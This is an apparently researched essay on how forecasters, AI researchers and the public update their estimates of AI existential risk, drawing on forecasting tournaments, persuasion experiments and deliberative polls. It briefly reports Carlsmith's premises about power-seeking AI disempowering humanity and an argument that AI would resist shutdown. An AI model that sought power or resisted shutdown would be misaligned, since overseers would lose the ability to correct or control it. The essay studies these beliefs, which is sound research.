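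Another participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the AI-concerned people understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with the substantial criticisms of their position. This fits McCluskey's account, since he too noticed nobody with real expertise in machine learning. If both are right, two groups in the tournament were trying to settle whether AI progress was hype when few people in either could explain in detail how the systems worked.

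Some participants did not understand the questions. One participant recalled forecasters who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who estimated that fewer than 100 humans were still to be born. Another had a teammate who believed that extinction could not happen unless God decided on it.

Laird would have preferred calls to comment threads. Laird had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their beliefs, but could not recall one in a thread where people reply hours or days apart. Laird accepted that calls would have been hard to organise and would have made the exchanges harder for researchers to analyse.

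The 2023 project partly tested this idea by adding calls and moderators. The participant who found the AI-concerned shallow on machine learning also followed that project and said that FRI had put much more effort into finding the sources of disagreement. Forecasts still barely moved, but most of the discussion remained on a forum.

Even that project left a large gap in understanding, which FRI's staff noticed afterwards. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Yet the skeptics did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. To find out why, FRI reread their written reasons and held three follow-up calls. The skeptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, that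 physical skills would lag behind mental ones, that AI might run out of useful training data, and that society might choose not to deploy it widely. Since moderators who had spent two months on the debate still had to ask, a concerned participant with four hours of calls may well not have known how the skeptics reconciled these two beliefs.

### Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's premises

A separate project asked superforecasters to read Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk and judge its argument step by step. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the review with Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplies their probabilities.

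Earlier reviewers of the report had filled in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which explained that even rough probabilities were better than words like "plausible". Carlsmith offered to answer the reviewers' questions by email or on a call while they read. The superforecasters completed a very similar survey, which also asked whether splitting an argument into many premises leads people to give numbers that are too low.

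In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, wrote reviews and gave forecasts on their own. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added their judgments. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The superforecasters' figures are medians:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | September 2022 | May 2023 |
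|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% |
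| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much less worried about the second. Their first three figures multiply to about 42%, compared with about 21% for his, and their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for his. So they did not think AI progress was hype, and they thought it quite likely that dangerous systems would be easier to build than safe ones. They disagreed with Carlsmith about whether such systems would get far enough to take power from everyone, and whether that would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the second question as largely one of ethics.

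It is hard to say whether reading the report changed the estimates of Good Judgment's reviewers, because the published forecasts begin after they had received it. The closest comparison is with the XPT, which was running at the same time. Its superforecasters ended at 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the reviewers' first median was 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in date and definition, but it gives no sign that a full-length argument left people much more worried than forum threads did. The reviewers who knew more about AI did not give higher estimates either. The ten AI experts had a median of about 0.15%, compared with about 0.35% for the other reviewers who gave a single number.

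Between September and May the overall estimate roughly tripled, moving towards Carlsmith's, but the median for each of the six premises moved away from his. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime and new people had joined, so the argument may have contributed little to the rise. The mismatch also suggests that some superforecasters were not reasoning through the premises as Carlsmith does. The May medians multiply to about 0.2%, while the group's direct answer was 1%. The product of the medians need not match the median overall estimate, but individual answers could be inconsistent too. One reviewer's six figures from September multiply to 0.4%, yet the same person gave 15% for all six together. That reviewer may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, or may have judged the conclusion directly and treated the premises as a separate exercise.

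The May 2023 figures are an outdated guide to superforecasters' views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, over eight waves of surveys, the level of AI impact superforecasters most often considered most likely rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews, but their arguments did not move him much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, where they have little track record, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He also suspected that much of the dispute was about how much weight to give each consideration, which is harder to argue about than which considerations apply. Still, he became somewhat more skeptical of his own estimate, because he would have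 raised it if theirs had been higher.

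## Do people change their minds when they first meet the case for AI risk?

Many people in FRI's projects already knew the main arguments against their own position. Perhaps people change their views most in their first few hours with an argument. If so, months of debate would do little to change the views of people who already know the arguments, however well they engage. Newcomers should change their views more, and most of that change should last.

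### An evening at Harvard

The most direct comparison of newcomers with better-informed people comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, one of the paper's two authors, made the case for AI risk for about 13 minutes. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist and the paper's other author, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

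The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Because the question included that assumption and had no deadline, the answers are not comparable with the XPT's forecasts for 2100.

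About 180 people attended, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across both. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The paper's abstract gives this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the shift sound larger than it was, since 54 of the 89 people (61%) did not change their answer, 29 went up and six went down. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

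The second survey also asked how much people had heard about the subject before that day:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and the totals imply that this person moved up.)

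This is the pattern we would expect if people change their minds mostly in their first hours with the argument. The groups gave similar estimates before the talk, so having less room to rise does not explain why the better-informed people stayed put. But the numbers are small. The 60% of newcomers who moved up are nine people, and their estimates rose by about 20 points on average, or roughly one answer range. The two experts who moved down are even weaker evidence, because two people who each move up or down at random will both move down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

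The result is hard to generalize because everyone there had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Even the newcomers initially put the chance of disaster at around 50%, so their reactions are weak evidence of how someone who starts at 0.1% would react.

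Without a control group, it is also unclear whether the arguments caused the shift. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data favour a real upward shift by 3,734 to 1 over the hypothesis that people who change their answer are equally likely to go up or down. But answers could tend to rise even if the arguments persuaded nobody. People who have just spent an hour with an author may give a higher number out of politeness, perhaps especially newcomers with no firm number of their own. Giving the same survey twice to a similar audience that heard a talk on another subject would have helped to separate these effects. The results also leave out the 40 people who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left unimpressed.

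The familiarity question is also flawed, because people answered it only after the event. Someone who was surprised a lot by the talk might conclude that they had known only a little beforehand, and that alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

Audience members who had heard a great deal about AI risk did not arrive more worried than those who had heard a little, as they should have if a first encounter raised people's estimates for good. The effect of their own first encounter may have faded, or the newcomers who chose to come may have been unusually worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again later, so their data can't distinguish these explanations.

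### Essays and headlines with a comparison group

Years before the XPT, Scott Alexander ran an experiment that did include a comparison group, using readers of his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. As *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* explains, he assigned about 3,600 people one of five essays each, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays made the case for AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Some 70% of people said they finished their essay.

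Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The effects of the four AI essays did not differ significantly from each other, but they did differ from the placebo's. When Alexander surveyed people again a month later, about two thirds of the effect remained, though more than a third of the people did not return for the second survey. A commenter pointed out that readers could tell whether their essay was trying to persuade them, so some of the rise may have been politeness.

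Alexander was surprised that people with only a little familiarity, about 38% of the sample, did not change much more than the rest. Their concern rose by 0.8 points. But the overall average of 0.5 includes them, so if both figures cover the same mix of essays, everyone else must have risen by only about 0.3:

0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5

By this calculation, readers less familiar with the topic changed their views more than twice as much as the others, as at Harvard, though Alexander judged the difference small given the noise. Still, a shift of half a point out of ten is modest for reading a long essay, and Alexander's readers were unusually receptive to the subject.

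Much shorter material has a smaller but detectable effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomized experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group saw none. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Many participants had probably heard the claim before 2024, so the headlines were as much a reminder as a first encounter.

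Participants in these studies could not argue back. The best controlled evidence on conversation concerns a different subject. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Telling the system to be brief cut its side of the conversation from about 1,200 words to about 600 without detectably weakening the effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did weaken the effect. So a short exchange can change beliefs when it gives people relevant facts. That fits McCluskey's experience of a discussion that ran out of material after a couple of weeks. But the finding may not carry over well to AI risk, because much of the dispute about 2100 concerns how to weigh considerations that both sides know, whereas someone who believes in a conspiracy can be wrong about checkable facts.

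### Worry and probability

Alexander measured concern, and Hoes and Gilardi measured ratings. Neither measure is a forecast, and a person can become more worried without changing their estimate of the odds. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article. That result doesn't show how many would have raised a stated probability, or by how much.

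*Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Before and after seeing a media item about AI risk, participants ranked the events that could cause human extinction in the next century and gave a percentage chance. On average, 40% of them ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. The ranking is easier to shift than the probability, since anyone who has just read about AI is more likely to think of it. The mean probability they gave for extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This rise is close to the one at Harvard, although these participants started from a much lower figure.

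People can also say that AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but didn't name AI, so only about 2% did both. Few people who believed that humanity would probably die out could sensibly rank another issue above it, so many of the 27% may have been expressing a general mood.

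Conversely, an estimate can become more alarming without changing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% chance of catastrophe as shorthand for deep uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane or a drug.

Campaigners often also want to know whether a message makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. Of six themes, existential risk scored lowest, and jobs and children scored highest. The study didn't record anyone's beliefs before and after they read the messages, so it doesn't show that the existential messages failed to change what people thought was likely.

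### How much of the case AI experts have met

AI researchers have not necessarily heard the arguments about extinction. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they would have a reason to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on whether each argument was valid. Those who rejected the second mostly replied that designers would not build systems with such incentives, or that oversight would catch the problem.

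Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months after their interviews, and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. These are striking figures for an hour's conversation, but people were reporting on themselves to their own interviewer, and there was no comparison group. The researchers gave no probabilities before and after, and a lasting effect on beliefs could include becoming more confident that the arguments fail. There were hints that the interviews affected newcomers more, but there was too little data to tell. Arkose, a nonprofit that made similar calls to 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, reported that 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Since Arkose's purpose was to draw people into the field, many of those who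 took a call were probably already open to it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed experts on what they know. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, but the true share is higher, because another 16% knew a little about it and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing what it meant. Still, most respondents could not have explained the term, which names a central step in the argument for AI risk.

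They may have known the idea without knowing its name, since about half agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term well.

Concern did not depend on knowing the arguments either. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements, unless quite different people answered the two questions. Even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could agree with the first statement.

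Field argues that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, because the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The survey was also taken only once, so it can't show whether learning the arguments made people worried or whether people who were already worried were more likely to read them. Some respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job. Including them would produce a correlation even if reading the arguments had never changed a skeptic's mind.

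In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person a short reading, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. People rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did no better than the magazine article. Field takes this as a sign of firm worldviews, but the experiment could as easily have been too small to detect a change. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, and an effect like the one in Alexander's experiment would be easy to miss in groups that small. The choice of reading may matter too. In a pilot with 28 researchers, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* found that they preferred technical pieces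 written for their own field to more philosophical ones.

If people mostly change their minds when they first meet the case for AI risk, that helps explain why eight weeks of debate between people who already knew the subject did so little in 2023. But it can't explain why one camp came away from its first encounter with a risk estimate near 0.1% and the other with one near 25%. The people convinced by the first encounter may have gone into AI safety, or at least stayed interested, while the rest became the skeptics whom FRI later recruited. Testing this would require forecasts from the same people before they heard the case, soon after, and again after months of arguing about it. Alexander followed readers for a month and Gates followed researchers for about six, but neither collected forecasts, and FRI's first forecasts came from many people who had heard the case years before.

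## What do deliberative polls show about time, reading and talk?

Since the 1990s, political scientists have surveyed people on subjects other than AI risk before they hear an argument, just after, and sometimes months later. Their main tool is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public answers the same questions before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the method in 1988, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* An ordinary poll records what people think even if they have barely thought about the subject, and Fishkin wanted to know what they would think with good information and a few days to consider it.

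The organisers survey a random sample on a set of policy proposals and invite the respondents to a weekend event, covering their costs and usually paying them a small fee. Those who accept receive a booklet with the main arguments for and against each proposal, which advisers with opposing views have often checked for balance. At the event, the organisers randomly assign people to groups of roughly ten to twenty. A trained moderator takes each group through the competing arguments without hinting at a view. The groups agree on questions and put them to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone privately retakes the survey. In the stronger designs, a control group from the same population answers both surveys but gets no booklet and does not attend. The groups don't vote or seek a common position, so nobody has to reveal their final views.

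People who complained about the XPT wanted several features of deliberative polls, including live conversation, moderators and more contact with thoughtful people on the other side. If forecasts stayed the same because the tournament lacked these features, deliberative polls should change people's views.

### How far opinions move in a weekend

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, report that 869 people answered the first survey and 301 came to the event. Those who came spent about 11 hours in working sessions, including five and a half in small groups and five questioning experts and members of parliament.

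Average answers changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of the 52 questions. Participants became less keen on punishment, and their average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. They also became more protective of suspects' rights and less confident in extra policing. The average answer on the death penalty hardly moved, from 3.80 to 3.79, but 42% of people changed their answers, and those changes cancelled out.

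Luskin and colleagues then combined related questions into five indices, each running from 0 to 1. The averages moved by 0.03 to 0.06, or 3% to 6% of the scale, which is a smaller change than 35 significant results might suggest. They argue that nobody should expect very large average shifts, because many people start near the view they would hold with full information and others move in opposite directions.

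The participants did learn a lot about the subject. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, while their general knowledge of British politics stayed about the same. But this poll had no control group, so the evidence that the event changed their views comes partly from comparing participants who knew more with those who knew less. On four of the five indices, participants who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved further than those who answered none correctly, by 7% to 10% of the scale, in the direction the whole sample moved. This measures what people knew at the end, not how much they had learned. Luskin and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that people who start out well informed also learn the most, which a short quiz can't detect. If they are wrong, the result shows only that more knowledgeable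 people moved more.

America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, covered harder subjects. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* on 523 registered voters who completed the weekend and a control group of 844 others who answered the questions without attending. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and each subject had small-group discussions and a panel, which suggests around three hours per subject.

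Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarized, meaning that at least 15% of each party had started at opposite ends of the scale and that most of each party was on opposite sides. Democrats and Republicans ended closer together on 22 of the 26. These five give an idea of the range:

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
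|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these changes are very large for a weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back fell from 79% to 40%. But the average gap across all 26 proposals narrowed by a little under a quarter, from about 3.9 points to 3.0.

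The parties would probably have moved somewhat closer on the most polarized proposals even without deliberation, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one next time, and someone at 0 or 10 can move in only one direction. But the control group's answers barely changed, and on 20 of the 26 proposals the parties converged significantly more among participants than among controls, which addresses most of this concern. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals.

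Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the narrowing occurred because partisans had formed their views on one-sided arguments and had never seriously considered the other party's. Partisans also warmed to their opponents. On a scale of feeling from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14.

### Whether the change lasts

Ten months after the Dallas weekend, in July 2020, the organisers surveyed the participants and the control group again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from most liberal to most conservative. By the time of this survey, the participants had moved a long way back towards their original positions, and compared with the control group, the long-term effect on their policy views seemed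 to have disappeared. They had gone home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign.

The researchers did find a lasting difference in how people planned to vote. Shortly before the November 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points among the controls. The researchers attribute this to the weekend making people more engaged with politics and more inclined to vote in line with their policy views. It is odd, though, that the event had such a large effect on voting intentions a year later, when its effect on opinions had faded, and one would want to see the result repeated in another poll before relying on it.

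The fading matters for AI risk because a change measured on the last afternoon of an event may overstate the arguments' effect. Participants in the XPT and the 2023 collaboration took part from home over weeks or months, while continuing their usual reading and conversations. Someone briefly persuaded by a good call had until the final survey to return to their earlier view.

### Whether reading or talking does the work

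Participants in deliberative polls read, listen and talk, and they know beforehand that they will soon have to discuss the subject with strangers. Researchers disagree about which of these changes minds.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia. A citizens' jury is smaller than a deliberative poll, and its members hear evidence and then deliberate. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer call much of what happened in the information phase "deliberation within", meaning that people argued the matter out in their own heads. The finding is suggestive, but it comes from a single jury. If the jurors got their information first, as juries normally do, there was also less left for the discussion to change.

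Fishkin and his co-authors take the opposite view in their 2021 paper. They write that when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. One of the two studies they cite is *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010), which reports an experiment built into a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002.

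The New Haven poll covered two local issues: whether to expand the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Of the 1,032 people who answered the first survey, 133 attended. Everyone received a booklet covering both issues. The organisers then randomly assigned half of the 16 small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax-sharing in the afternoon, and the other half to do the reverse. Everyone answered the survey again between the two sessions. By then, both halves had received the same booklet and had the same weeks to talk to friends and family, so any difference between them on an issue should come from the morning's session.

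On tax-sharing, the difference was stark. Farrar and colleagues measured support for sharing by agreement or with state encouragement against support for local control, on an index from −1 to 1. The groups that had discussed the issue moved by 0.313 towards sharing. The groups that had only had the booklet moved by −0.012, which is to say not at all. By the end of the weekend, after their own session on the issue, those groups had moved by 0.318. (One sentence in the preprint swaps the two halves' lunchtime figures, but the text around it makes the order clear.)

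On the airport, by contrast, people who had discussed it moved by 0.168 and those who had not discussed it moved by 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on this issue happened before the weekend, through reading and casual conversation. So the New Haven study supports Fishkin's claim on one of its two issues and leaves it doubtful on the other.

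Farrar and colleagues think opinions changed less on the airport than on tax-sharing because people already knew about the airport. In the previous year, the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion and seven on tax-sharing. Before the poll, participants got 39% of the factual questions about the airport right and 25% of those about tax-sharing. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomized trials, reports that other deliberative polls have also found larger changes on less prominent issues.

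Even the result on tax-sharing doesn't isolate the effect of talk. The morning session included questions to a panel of experts as well as group discussion. Those who attended it gained 40 percentage points on the factual questions about tax-sharing, against 6 points for those who discussed the airport, so the session taught people facts that the booklet apparently had not. The participants may have changed their minds because they talked, because they listened to experts, or because a scheduled session made them pay attention to something they had skimmed at home.

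A larger European poll gives some support to Goodin and Niemeyer. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analysed a three-day event near Brussels in 2009 at which 348 people from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. They answered the survey when recruited in April, on arrival, at the end of the event, and in August. A control group of 729 answered in April and August only. All the averages are on scales from 0 to 10:

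| | April | On arrival | End of event | August | Controls, April → August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 → 5.10 |
| Importance of immigration | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 → 5.61 |
| Favours fighting climate change over growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 → 5.80 |
| Importance of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 → 7.62 |

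On all four measures, more than half of the rise between April and the end of the event had happened by the time people arrived. By then they had received briefing materials and knew what they would discuss, but they had not yet attended any sessions. The European election campaign may have caused some of the early rise, and nobody surveyed the control group in May to check. But the control group had changed little by August, so preparation at home probably accounts for a good part of the early rise. The changes also held up better than those from Dallas, though only over two months.

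Sanders then looked for the causes of the changes. He tested whether the people who came were unusual, had gained knowledge, had a good group discussion, had moved towards their group's average, or had found the booklet, the experts, the politicians or informal chats useful. None of these explained the changes satisfactorily, and different factors seemed to matter for different attitudes.

This fits poorly with the British finding that knowledge was associated with change, but Sanders had to rely on weak measures. He used participants' own ratings of the quality of discussion, because the project could afford to analyse the recorded discussions of only seven of the 25 groups. He also couldn't rule out that people who spend a weekend talking about immigration are more open to persuasion than people who stay at home. Comparing participants with a control group that was never invited can't rule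 that out either, even if the two groups are similar on every characteristic measured.

Critics argue that people in small groups change their views because they bend to each other. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, considers whether discussion makes members of a group more alike, pushes the group towards an extreme, or pulls it towards the views of its dominant members. The Manchester data cover the first two effects. Across 20 groups and five indices, members became more alike in 53 cases out of 100, and the group's average moved further from the middle of the scale in 46. Both figures are about what chance would produce. The organisers ran these checks themselves, and the centre that promotes deliberative polling funds its research with fees from a trademark on the name, so independent analyses would be welcome.

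### Paying people to watch the other side's news

An experiment on American television viewers comes closer to testing the effect of hours, because it gave people a lot of exposure to the other side and no conversation. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, who watched it for about 14 hours a week (Taylor 2022, *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN*). According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR 2022), they paid more than 300 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN, which conservatives tend to distrust, instead of Fox, and quizzed them regularly on the content. Those viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

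The experiment ran for a month in September 2020, so a typical viewer watched about 25 hours of the other side's news. That is close to the 31 hours that the median concerned participant spent on FRI's entire 2023 project. Unlike FRI, Broockman and Kalla decided which participants would put in the time.

PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, which summarises the version published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, reports that the viewers learned things and their attitudes became more moderate. In an interview in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot describes the mechanism that Broockman and Kalla emphasise, partisan coverage filtering, in which each channel selectively reports information according to whether it helps its side. People who switched channels therefore heard facts that someone who watches only one channel never hears.

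This is fairly good evidence that long exposure to opposing material can shift committed people without any discussion. The exposure seems to have worked because Fox viewers lacked facts that CNN was reporting every day. That reason may not apply to AI risk, since FRI's skeptics and concerned participants had read many of the same things and drawn different conclusions. The experiment also replaced Fox with CNN, so part of the effect may come from people hearing less from their own side. FRI never asked anyone to stop reading the forums and blogs they agreed with.

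Few of these viewers would have done it on their own. According to PolitiFact, Broockman told an audience that partisan media have power partly because their viewers "don't want to watch alternatives". People may need money or some other inducement to spend 25 hours on the opposing case, which would make time and incentives hard to separate.

### Deliberative polls about AI

Since 2023 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several polls on AI. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum on chatbots that it ran with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people served as controls. The lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes a forum that the lab and Meta held in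 October 2024 on how AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, should behave towards users.

Both forums asked participants whether AI had positive impacts on their lives. The share who thought so rose in each of these countries:

| Country and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain, 2023 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
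| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% |

These figures cover participants only and don't subtract any change among the controls. Even unadjusted, the shifts are between 4 and 12 percentage points, and outside events can have a larger effect. Americans who took part in the lab's Industry-Wide Forum in 2025 ended at 47.2%, below where the 2023 participants started. The samples were different, but the comparison suggests that two years of news changed American opinion more than a weekend of discussion did.

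The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado, with control groups. The poll covered the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make or inform decisions about people. More AI companies have since joined, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) announced a wider forum for later that year.

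These polls were about products and rules, and none was about whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Taking part mostly made people somewhat more favourable to AI, while an hour with an author who thinks it may kill everyone made the Harvard audience more alarmed. Which way newcomers' views shift probably depends a good deal on what the organisers present to them.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

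Voters in Dallas changed their views after about three hours per subject, which challenges the idea that the AI camps needed more time. Part of the explanation is that many members of the public don't have firm opinions to begin with. Luskin and colleagues cite many studies in which people give different answers when asked the same political question twice, many of them almost at random. Reading a booklet and thinking for a weekend can easily change such people's views. FRI's participants had settled views, so they were more like the people of New Haven considering the airport than the same people considering tax-sharing.

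Firm opinions can still change, as those of Republicans in Dallas did on immigration. If Fishkin and colleagues are right that those partisans had never seriously encountered the other side's arguments, the AI camps again had less room to change their minds, because each had already encountered most of the other's. Skeptics such as Claire and Gus would be exceptions, because they seemed to have missed the argument from instrumental convergence. A moderator with a checklist of arguments, as in a deliberative poll, might have made a difference for them.

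Ratings of support and probability estimates also mean different things. Someone who moves from 0 to 1 on a scale of support has become slightly less opposed to a proposal, and their earlier answer can't be called wrong, whereas someone who moves from 0.1% to 10% has decided that an event is a hundred times likelier than they thought. It would be strange if a few hours of conversation made many people do that, and a half-point shift on a five-point scale doesn't help predict how often it should happen.

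Measured as a percentage change, however, the 2023 collaboration's result looks less exceptional than its reputation suggests. The gap between the two groups' average forecasts fell by about 16%, from 27.9 percentage points to 23.3. In Dallas, the average gap on the most polarized proposals fell by 23%. The comparison is crude because the scales differ and FRI had no control group. Still, closing most of the gap through eight weeks of argument would have been more than deliberative polls usually achieve.

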